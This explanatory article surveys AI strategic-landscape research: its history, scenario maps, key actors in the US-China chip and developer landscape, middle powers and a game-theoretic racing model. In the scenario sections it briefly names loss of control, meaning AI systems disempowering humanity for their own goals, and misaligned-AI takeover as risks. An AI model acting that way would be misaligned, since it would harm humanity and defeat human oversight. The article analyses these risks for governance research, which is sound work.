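# The strategic landscape of AI development: key actors, main dynamics, and the case of the United States and China

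## What strategic-landscape research is and where it came from

Strategic-landscape research is the study of who can shape the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), what drives their choices, and which facts would change what anyone should do. It is part of AI governance, the wider field concerned with the norms, laws and institutions around AI, and it borrows from international relations, economics, forecasting and computer science. Most of its researchers work in think tanks, universities and nonprofits, and a few work inside AI companies. They usually produce lists of the actors who matter, sets of scenarios, or catalogues of the questions on which experts disagree.

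### Basic terms

The *strategic landscape* is the set of actors, resources, incentives and uncertainties that determine how advanced AI develops and who controls it. An *actor* is a person, firm, agency or state whose choices could change either. A *dynamic* is a recurring pattern of interaction whose result no single actor chooses. The usual example is a *race*, in which each side gains from finishing first and speeds up because the other might win. The political scientist Allan Dafoe connected actors and dynamics in the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's CISAC. He asked who the relevant actors are, what they want and what they can do, and then how they could escape a dangerous dynamic such as an international arms race.

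A *crux* is a question whose answer would change which view or policy a person favours. Suppose two officials disagree about restricting a rival's access to chips, and both would change their minds depending on how soon the rival could make its own. That question is a crux between them, and researching it would be more useful than arguing further about the policy. *Strategic clarity* means knowing which intermediate goals would improve the outcome if achieved.

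A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Some writers reserve the term *superintelligence* for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

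### How the field took shape

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 14, "The strategic picture", Bostrom considers which direction humanity as a whole should take and distinguishes two standpoints for judging this. From the person-affecting standpoint, a change is good if it benefits people who already exist, while the impersonal standpoint also counts it as good to bring new people with worthwhile lives into existence. The choice of standpoint affects how quickly to proceed, because people alive now may benefit from speed while later generations benefit from caution.

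Bostrom's last chapter is about what to do under so much uncertainty. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 29* summarize one answer, which is to search for *crucial considerations*. These are ideas that could change a view so much that a measure once thought helpful turns out to be harmful. The modern idea of cruxes is closely related.

Some people thought there was nothing to analyse yet. The same notes quote Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared work on AI turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds of years away. That timescale now looks too long, since by 2025 Amadori and colleagues could point to several companies whose declared aim was superintelligence. Dafoe (2019) gives a more general reply in the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, quoting the physicist Leo Szilard on the early days of nuclear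 research. Enrico Fermi gave a chain reaction about a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution.

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that progress was slow because the important questions were entangled and badly defined, and no existing discipline had the methods for them. Flynn called the work of separating these questions so that other people can study them *disentanglement research*. In Flynn's view, nobody could say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether there should be a national AI laboratory, until the larger picture was clearer. Most policy work therefore had to wait, since a bad law is hard to reverse and an arms race is harder to stop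 than to start. The weakness of this advice is that governments set their own timetables. The European Commission was drafting its AI regulation within a few years, and researchers who wanted to influence it had to comment before the larger picture was clear.

Dafoe, whose governance group 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* describes as an outgrowth of the same institute, supplied the first widely used plan of the territory. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divides the research into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a city:

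- The technical landscape covers what AI can do, how inputs such as compute, talent and data turn into progress, and how hard it is to make systems safe. In the city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers the motives of firms, governments, publics and researchers, and the harmful patterns they can fall into together. In the city, these are the developers, residents and businesses who want different things.
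- Ideal governance covers what people would build if they could cooperate. In the city, this is the master plan.

The 2019 slides add policy as a fourth cluster, meaning the translation of long-term goals into near-term action. Dafoe motivated the whole agenda with a thought experiment in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman capabilities in strategic areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory and governments should do. His point was that hardly anyone had prepared an answer.

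Funders lacked answers too. Muehlhauser (2021) wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that grantmakers could not tell which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. ("Longtermist" work is motivated by effects on the very long-run future.) The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* tried to address this by asking 229 knowledgeable people in late 2022, among other things, how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals; 107 replied. Such a survey can show where specialists agree, but not whether they are right.

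*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke 2022) describes how research is supposed to turn into action. Strategy research identifies high-level goals, and tactics research finds plans for reaching them. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, advocacy puts the request to the right person at the right time, and civil servants or companies carry it out. For the goal of weakening the incentive to race, one plan in Clarke's list is a tool for sharing the benefits of AI widely. Dafoe's slides describe such a tool, a "windfall clause" under which a company would promise to distribute profits above some enormous threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, to humanity at large. Someone would then have to draft the clause, find companies willing to sign it and see that they paid. Clarke adds that the later stages also inform the earlier ones, since advocates learn which goals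 are politically hopeless.

Clarke divides strategy research into targeted and exploratory work. Researchers do targeted work to help answer another question they already have in mind. For example, someone might estimate how much compute the human brain uses in order to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The predicted date affects which goals make sense, since slowly growing a large body of experts looks less promising if little time remains. Exploratory work starts without a precise idea of its use. Clarke's example is a researcher who studies China's industrial policy expecting it to help with many strategic questions, without yet knowing which. Neither kind has to be broad in scope. Clarke counts the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's mapping of the semiconductor supply chain as strategy research, although that Washington think tank works mainly on tactics and policy.

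By 2023 the literature was large enough to need a guide. Maas (2023), in LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, organises it around *strategic parameters*, the features of the world that largely determine what kind of challenge AI governance is. Technical parameters include how fast AI advances and how hard it is to align (to give it the goals its developers intend). Deployment parameters concern who is likely to build advanced systems and how they will use them. Governance parameters concern when and how intervention could work. A parameter becomes a crux when different views of it lead people to different plans. Maas found more organised work on describing the problem than on concrete proposals, and guessed that the review covered at most about 70% of the relevant research, much of which is never published.

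An earlier draft by Maas, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, distinguishes strategic clarity, consensus and coherence, a distinction the field still needs. Strategic clarity is a well-grounded account of the problem, the available options and a route from one to the other. Strategic consensus is everyone sharing the same account. Strategic coherence is less demanding than consensus, since different groups may follow different accounts as long as they do not wreck each other's efforts. A field can have clarity without consensus, and Maas thought that might even be better.

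### What a finished map looks like

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is one of the fullest maps of the strategic landscape so far. It sorts possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios and lists about 400 related research questions. Barnett and Scher are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophe and extinction from AI.

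In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and at some point use them to impose a moratorium that might last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. That control would require a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI below a danger threshold by threatening to disrupt any rival project that crosses it.

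Barnett and Scher then rate each scenario on four risks. Loss of control means AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of their own goals. Misuse means malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for example with a biological weapon. War means conflict between great powers. Bad lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

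| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project limits misuse by keeping powerful models with a few actors, but it provokes other countries and concentrates power. Light-Touch provokes other countries less but lets dangerous capabilities spread.

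The ratings in the first column depend on Barnett and Scher's belief that loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and that learning to align such systems may take decades. They state this belief openly, refer readers elsewhere for the argument, and describe the ratings as their own analysis. Given the belief, any scenario in which companies or governments press on to superintelligence has to score High. A reader who expects developers to solve the problem in time would lower those two scores, and the National Project would then look much less reckless, though its ratings for war and lock-in would not change. The table also has no column for feasibility. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt and concede that the political will for one is missing, so the halt's Low ratings assume that countries have managed to agree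 on it and enforce it.

Amadori and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements in experts' published statements and found three "doctrines". Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They reason that AI will take over AI research, so that even a small lead compounds, and that the leader can then turn its AI into weapons and defences no rival can match. They also assume that the builders will stay in control of what they build. Adherents of the extinction doctrine also expect AI to advance this quickly, but they reject the assumption that its builders will stay in control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. They worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and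 mass manipulation.

Which doctrine someone holds depends mostly on how far and how fast they expect AI to advance and whether they think people can control it. The first column of Barnett and Scher's table sets out the extinction doctrine, while their National Project makes sense only to someone who holds the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them.

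### What a map is for

A map of the strategic landscape is useful when it separates measures that make sense under almost any view from measures that depend on a particular view. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine "strategic visions", or high-level ideas of how to get safely to a world with powerful AI. They rate each vision on its feasibility and on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. In their scheme, a person's answers to the cruxes lead to a vision, and the vision leads to policy objectives. *Visions of Victory*, a BlueDot course page built around the report, groups the visions by whether control is private or governmental and whether development is centralised or distributed.

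Some objectives are desirable under almost all nine visions, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, which makes their models and methods harder to steal. Widening the American lead over China looks valuable to someone who wants the United States to come out on top, but much less so to someone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power. An official unsure which vision is right can therefore support better security with some confidence, but has to resolve a key disagreement before supporting a wider lead. Better security could still be undesirable under a strategy of mutual sabotage threats, because those threats work only if each side's projects remain somewhat exposed to the other.

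CFG's *AI preparedness* applies the same method to Europe and offers twenty policy options that its researchers judged to perform well in all five of their scenarios. An old objection, raised by a participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group, is that choosing what is good in every scenario over what is best on average looks like a plain dislike of uncertainty, which is usually a poor guide to decisions. The same participant also gave the best defence of the method, which is that people tend to overrate the benefits of their favourite interventions and underrate the harms, and requiring options to do well in every scenario corrects for that.

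*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how narratives about AI's future carry assumptions about risk into policy and narrow the range of alternatives considered. A table of four scenarios can easily do the same. Barnett and Scher call theirs illustrative and expect reality to mix them, but a hurried reader may still take them for the only possibilities.

### Why the United States and China became the main case

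Interest in China goes back to the field's early years. In 2017, Flynn's list of the expertise that AI strategy most needed began with knowledge of Mandarin, Chinese politics or the Chinese machine-learning community. A year later, Dafoe asked how much it matters whether the leading developer is in the United States or China, and how large its lead is. By 2025, writing on AI strategy routinely paired the two countries. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania, treats the race to AGI chiefly as one between them. The notes to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) list three essays with "AI Race" in their titles from the magazine *Foreign Affairs* alone.

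The United States and China get particular attention partly because their rivalry is both commercial and military. Dafoe expected economic questions to lead only until AI gave states a real military benefit, after which security would dominate. Much of the advice in the field also depends on this relationship. Those who hope that democracies will stay ahead in AI name China as the serious contender, and each of Barnett and Scher's scenarios depends on the relationship in some way. The National Project is largely meant to keep powerful AI out of Chinese hands, the sabotage threats are between the two countries, and the main fear under Light-Touch is that a foreign government will steal what private companies have built. If either country refused to join a halt, it could carry on alone.

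## How analysts decide which actors matter

Many thousands of people and organisations have some influence on AI, so analysts have to leave most of them out. To choose whom to include, LawAI's review defines a *key actor* as one whose key decisions will significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, either directly (first-order) or by strongly affecting the decisions of others (second-order). A *key decision* directly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download makes a first-order decision that is hard to reverse, since nobody can recall the copies. A chip supplier that refuses to sell to that company has a second-order effect.

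### Tests for an actor

The definition does not tell an analyst how to spot a key actor in advance. Published lists imply four tests, although no single source sets them out together. An actor belongs on the list if it can do at least one of these things:

- build frontier models itself;
- deny others something they need, such as chips, electricity or money;
- make decisions that bind the builders, as a legislature, a licensing agency or a controlling shareholder can;
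- set the terms on which everyone else uses AI, through market rules, technical standards or licence conditions.

In LawAI's terms, building is first-order influence and the other three powers are second-order. That division comes from the literature, while the four-way list only summarises what analysts tend to do.

Many actors pass these tests, so analysts also need a counterfactual test. They imagine that an actor has disappeared and ask what would be different after everyone else adjusted. LawAI's definition does not include this step, but it is hard to judge whether an impact is "significant" without it. If one of five similar developers closed, its customers and engineers would move to the other four, and the delay to progress might be a few months. If the only maker of an essential machine closed, every developer would be held back for years. Much depends on how long the others have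 to adjust, because nearly every supplier is irreplaceable over a month but hardly any is over twenty years.

Lists of names go out of date quickly. In 2023 a LawAI review listed Adept, Aleph Alpha and Inflection among the leading firms pursuing AGI, and none of them competes at the frontier today. Its list of Chinese laboratories omitted DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in early 2025. The review did allow for future frontier laboratories that were still unknown.

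### A training run and its supply chain

Developers train a frontier model by running a very large number of specialised chips together for weeks or months. The supply chain for those chips is long and has several *chokepoints*, stages with so few suppliers that one of them can block everyone downstream.

The chain begins with the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. ASML depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss for its lenses and mirrors. If ASML disappeared, the machines already in factories would run for a while, but chipmakers could not add more. The Dutch government withholds export licences for EUV machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older equipment.

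Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips own no chip factories. They send their designs to a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips for others, usually TSMC in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), while Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 73%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% this year, because IDC defines the market more widely and includes companies that make their own chips. An analyst asking who could stop a training run needs a narrower definition than any of these, covering only the most advanced production lines.

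TSMC has rivals on those lines. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought chips made with the newest "2-nanometre" processes to market before TSMC did. But those chips were a laptop processor and a phone chip, and leading-edge capacity is short everywhere. TrendForce reports that customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity on the previous two generations. A developer who lost access to TSMC could turn to Intel or Samsung, but would face a long wait for capacity.

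An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, inferred from South Korean export statistics, of $8.7 billion in third-quarter HBM revenue for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Losing SK hynix would therefore do less damage now than in 2025, but the two Korean firms together still hold over four-fifths of the market.

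The American and Chinese supply chains diverge at the next stage, the chip itself. Most American developers use Nvidia's chips, but Google has its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. That is about a fifth of the world's total. Losing Nvidia would hurt OpenAI far more than Google, but losing TSMC would hurt both, because it makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

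Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips for data centres in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year before, and its share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000 and reached 28%. These IDC figures come from 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which also puts Alibaba's chip unit at 7%, Cambricon at 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. The shares appear to be based on the number of chips, regardless of their power, and IDC did not say which Nvidia models it included, so the shares are weak evidence of who could train a frontier model. Li (2026) makes the same distinction in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

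The finished chips go into data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

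Sites of that size need a lot of electricity, and a country with plenty of chips can still run short of it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model national AI power as growing until one input runs short, whether chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. A country can expand its own inputs or damage a rival's, and the paper's examples of damage range from economic coercion to Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it cannot show which input will run short first.

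Developers come late in the supply chain. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The companies that rent to them could seriously set them back by declining to renew, but would lose enormous revenue. Developers are easier to replace than most of their suppliers, but they top almost every list of important actors because they directly decide what to train and release.

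Governments influence several of these stages. The US government decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, and Chinese companies then need their own government's approval to import them (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026). A licensing agency can therefore create a shortage that the market would not have produced.

### How assumptions about the technology change the list

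Which actors matter depends partly on how fast analysts expect AI to progress. If progress is abrupt, for example because AI systems begin to automate AI research, the leader could pull away within months, before anyone could build new data centres or pass new laws. The actors who matter would then be the few developers already at the frontier, the companies that house their chips, and the officials who can give them orders immediately. If progress is gradual, more actors matter, because competitors have time to catch up, legislatures have time to act, and banks, hospitals and armies determine how much effect the technology has by how they adopt it.

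The actors that matter most differ across CFG's five scenarios for Europe. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development, and a government can use only the capacity it has already built. In Plateau, progress slows and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) spread, so the companies and public services that use AI become important. In Big AI, a handful of dominant providers matter most. In Arms Race, governments use their control over bottlenecks in the chip supply chain against rivals, and suppliers such as ASML and TSMC come under pressure from both sides. Diplomacy begins with a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, after which people who can negotiate safety standards and check compliance have more influence than they do today.

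Besides speed, analysts make assumptions about what advanced AI requires. LawAI's review separates the view that existing methods will lead to advanced AI if developers apply enough computing power from the view that someone must first have a new fundamental insight. The supply chain described above is the right place to look for key actors if the first view is correct, but if a new insight is needed, the decisive actor could be a university group that no list includes.

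Concentration of compute could also shorten the list of actors that matter, even without a sudden breakthrough. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves room for newcomers. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates that if two leaders together started with 20% of the world's supply and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this calculation naïve, and it assumes that someone keeps paying for the growth.

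### The trouble with "the United States" and "China"

Sentences such as "China wants to lead in AI" treat a country as a single actor with a single aim, a problem researchers noticed early. *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018) reports that Jade Leung, then at Oxford's Governance of AI Program, argued that governance plans had to include private firms because they were the only prominent actors openly trying to build AGI. In a separate project, the same programme studied China's official strategy and the power dynamics within the country.

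The main actors on each side are these:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance |
| Chips and data centres | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Huawei, SMIC, Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba, Tencent |
| National leadership | The president and the White House | The Communist Party's Central Committee and its Politburo; the State Council |
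| Ministries and agencies | Commerce Department, Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Ministry of Commerce, Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry |
| Other public bodies | Congress, the courts, states such as California | Provincial and city governments |

In the United States, the Commerce Department issues export licences, Congress can write the licensing rules into law or overturn them, and courts can block the actions of either body. California's regulations can affect companies' conduct far beyond its borders because so many companies are based or sell there. In China, the party leadership sets the direction and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into policy. The Cyberspace Administration requires companies to register their algorithms and carries out security assessments.

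Chip sales divide government and companies in both countries. The US government restricts exports to slow Chinese AI, which reduces Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly attacked the policy, saying it forces the company to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. The policy has also been inconsistent. Tighter controls on one Nvidia chip, the H20, halted official sales to China, yet by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. The Chinese government promotes domestic chips and makes companies ask permission to import Nvidia's. Chinese companies still took 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months, presumably because they wanted the best chips they could get.

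These examples mostly show companies disagreeing with their governments. A documented dispute between two ministries would be stronger evidence that the states themselves are divided, but the examples are enough to show where the shorthand misleads. Someone who assumes that "the United States" wants to keep chips from China will not expect the most valuable American chip company to campaign for selling them there. Companies can also present their own interests as the nation's, including when they promote the idea of a race.

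Speaking of a country as a single actor is less misleading when one body can both decide and enforce. "The United States banned the sale" is accurate enough if the Commerce Department has refused a licence. But this shorthand is a poor guide to whether the country would keep an agreement to slow AI development, because that would depend on Congress, the next president and several companies with different plans.

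### Whether middle powers matter

A *middle power* is a state with substantial resources that cannot set the rules for everyone by itself. Many analysts argue that middle powers have more influence over AI than the focus on Washington and Beijing suggests. Taiwan, the Netherlands, the Gulf states and the European Union are good test cases because each has a different claim to influence.

Taiwan has the strongest claim, though it matters mostly because of what might happen to it. A halt at TSMC would hurt nearly every American developer within months, and Intel and Samsung could not fill the gap quickly. But Taiwan could hardly use this power on purpose, because doing so would ruin its own most important company and anger the country whose support it needs against China.

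The Dutch case shows why analysts need to test the firm and the state separately. Without ASML there would be no new EUV machines. The Dutch government's role is smaller. It withheld the licences to export the machines to China after American pressure, and Washington could probably have blocked most of the same sales under its own rules because the machines contain American parts.

Gulf states have cheap energy, land and very large investment funds, and the United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. But other investors and sites could replace much of what they offer, and their data centres depend on American chips that need American licences. Without the Gulf states, computing would expand more slowly and at greater expense. They would matter more if electricity, which Clancy and Naugle treat as one possible limit on growth, became the scarcest input. However,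 large sites in the Gulf are within range of Iranian drones.

The European Union lags in building AI. CFG puts its share of the world's AI compute at 5%, and European companies received only 6% of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups in 2023. The EU's influence comes from regulation. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers take the rules seriously. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed the voluntary code of practice for such models.

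If the EU had no such rules, the same companies would probably train much the same models, but they would have to give outsiders less evidence about them. A company could also decide that operating in Europe was not worth the trouble, and CFG warns that the EU's leverage will shrink if its economy does. Europe is also not a single actor, since the Commission enforces the AI Act while the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports.

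Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that smaller states can gain influence as *technological swing states*, middle powers with real technical capacity that avoid tying themselves exclusively to either superpower. Tran reasons that because it is hard to see inside AI systems, the United States and China cannot verify each other's systems or promises, and so may come to rely on third parties who can audit, certify and translate between different sets of rules.

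Tran compares three countries through case studies and finds a different strategy in each. South Korea delays and hedges. It sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally, and it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, working with each power on particular tasks and offering a governance framework that industry groups have adopted as a template. India tries to change the topic of discussion, and used its 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put development and inclusion on the agenda.

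The Korean case is the best documented, and it shows how little such a strategy may secure. Washington could revoke the waivers, and by mid-2025 it was signalling that it might. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under a January 2025 American chip-export framework as a gain, but the Trump administration withdrew the framework that May. Tran chose all three countries because they looked like promising brokers, and did not compare them with a similar country that tried the same strategies and failed. The study therefore shows how a middle power might keep its options open, but not that any of the three changed what frontier developers do. Tran does not claim to have established a full causal theory.

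Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked for similar patterns in scientific papers. They collected nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus 1.2 million papers from other fields that cite them, and recorded which countries wrote papers together and cited each other each year. Raw counts would be misleading because large countries have many links with everyone. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 papers with France, while Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but France accounted for 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's. They therefore compared each link with what random partnering would produce, given how much each country collaborates and with how many partners. They called a collaboration significant if it averaged more than two standard deviations above that level from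 2017 to 2021.

By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have a significant tie with each other. They wrote more joint papers every few years, but the number fell further below what would be expected from their output. Among other large producers, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan drew closer to China and away from the United States.

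All three of Tran's swing states are in that last group, which fits poorly with the picture of brokers keeping an even distance from the United States and China. But the two studies measure different things. Gallo and colleagues track the direction of change, and a country can drift away from the United States while remaining close to it, as India does. Their collaboration data also end in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and exclude unpublished company research. Co-authorship is also a weak guide to strategic alignment. Taiwan's researchers drifted towards China over the same two decades in which TSMC became the main manufacturer of American AI chips.

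## How analysts find and test the dynamics that drive events

A list of actors does not show how their choices will combine. Two governments may race even though both would prefer to go slowly, and a company may cut its safety work because it overestimates how strong a rival is. Analysts cannot rerun the development of AI with one condition changed, so they rely on formal models, simulation games, written scenarios and historical analogies.

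### Formal models

A formal model is a set of exact assumptions from which a researcher works out what rational actors would do. Anyone can check that the conclusions, even surprising ones, follow from the assumptions, but the model cannot show that the assumptions are true. The simplest examples are payoff tables for racing and cooperating, which show why two sides might race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models how much safety the racers would give up.

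In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are as follows:

- **Capability (c).** Chance gives each team a level of ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses its precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Winning.** A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
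- **Disaster.** The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- **Enmity (e).** Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, so a large µ means that ability matters much more than skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

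Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three information conditions. Each team knows every team's capability under public information, only its own under private information, and not even its own under no information. They thought the no-information condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop or which approach would work.

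In the public case with two teams, suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. If the other team, the laggard, accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s. The laggard values that success at 1 − e, so defeat is worth s(1 − e) to it. If the laggard instead overtakes by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, it gets almost s − D. It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

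With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (the rivals' dislike of losing to each other) of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 0.8. If the leader chose safety of 0.3, the laggard would overtake it with safety just under 0.1 and accept a chance of disaster of about 0.9, because defeat is worth nothing to it. If the lead stays the same but enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.6. With enmity of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero.

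These probabilities are not estimates for any real race, because nobody knows how to convert the leads they are based on into months or chips. A lead of 0.2 means that the laggard would have to give up a fifth of full safety, on top of whatever the leader gives up, to draw level.

The information conditions produced the paper's most surprising result. With no information, two teams each choose safety of µ/2e, and with private information a team of capability c chooses c/(1 + e), in both cases up to a limit of 1. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster in two example settings is:

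| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rivals, ability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less hostile rivals, ability matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More information can raise the risk because teams learn when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting corners on safety would risk a victory it might have had safely. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, but it wins only if its rival is weak too, which rarely happens when capabilities vary widely. With public information, the danger comes from teams that discover they are close, since each can overtake the other with a small cut in safety. This happens more often than two weak teams meeting, because two strong teams can be close just as easily as two weak ones.

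Hiding laboratories' progress would not necessarily make the race safer. In the second row of the table, public information is safer than private, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also destroy the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Their clearest advice is to reduce enmity, for example through joint projects, because lower enmity never increases the danger in their model. Having fewer teams also makes the race safer, except when information is private and ability matters a lot. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks.

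Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Each point of safety lowers speed by one point, yet some safety work makes a product better, since customers want AI that reliably does what they ask. The teams also agree on how dangerous each shortcut is, whereas real developers disagree about this more than about almost anything else. A team that wrongly believes its AI is safe will not think it is taking a risk. Each team moves only once, so it cannot wait, learn, negotiate or steal. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck has no effect on the outcome.

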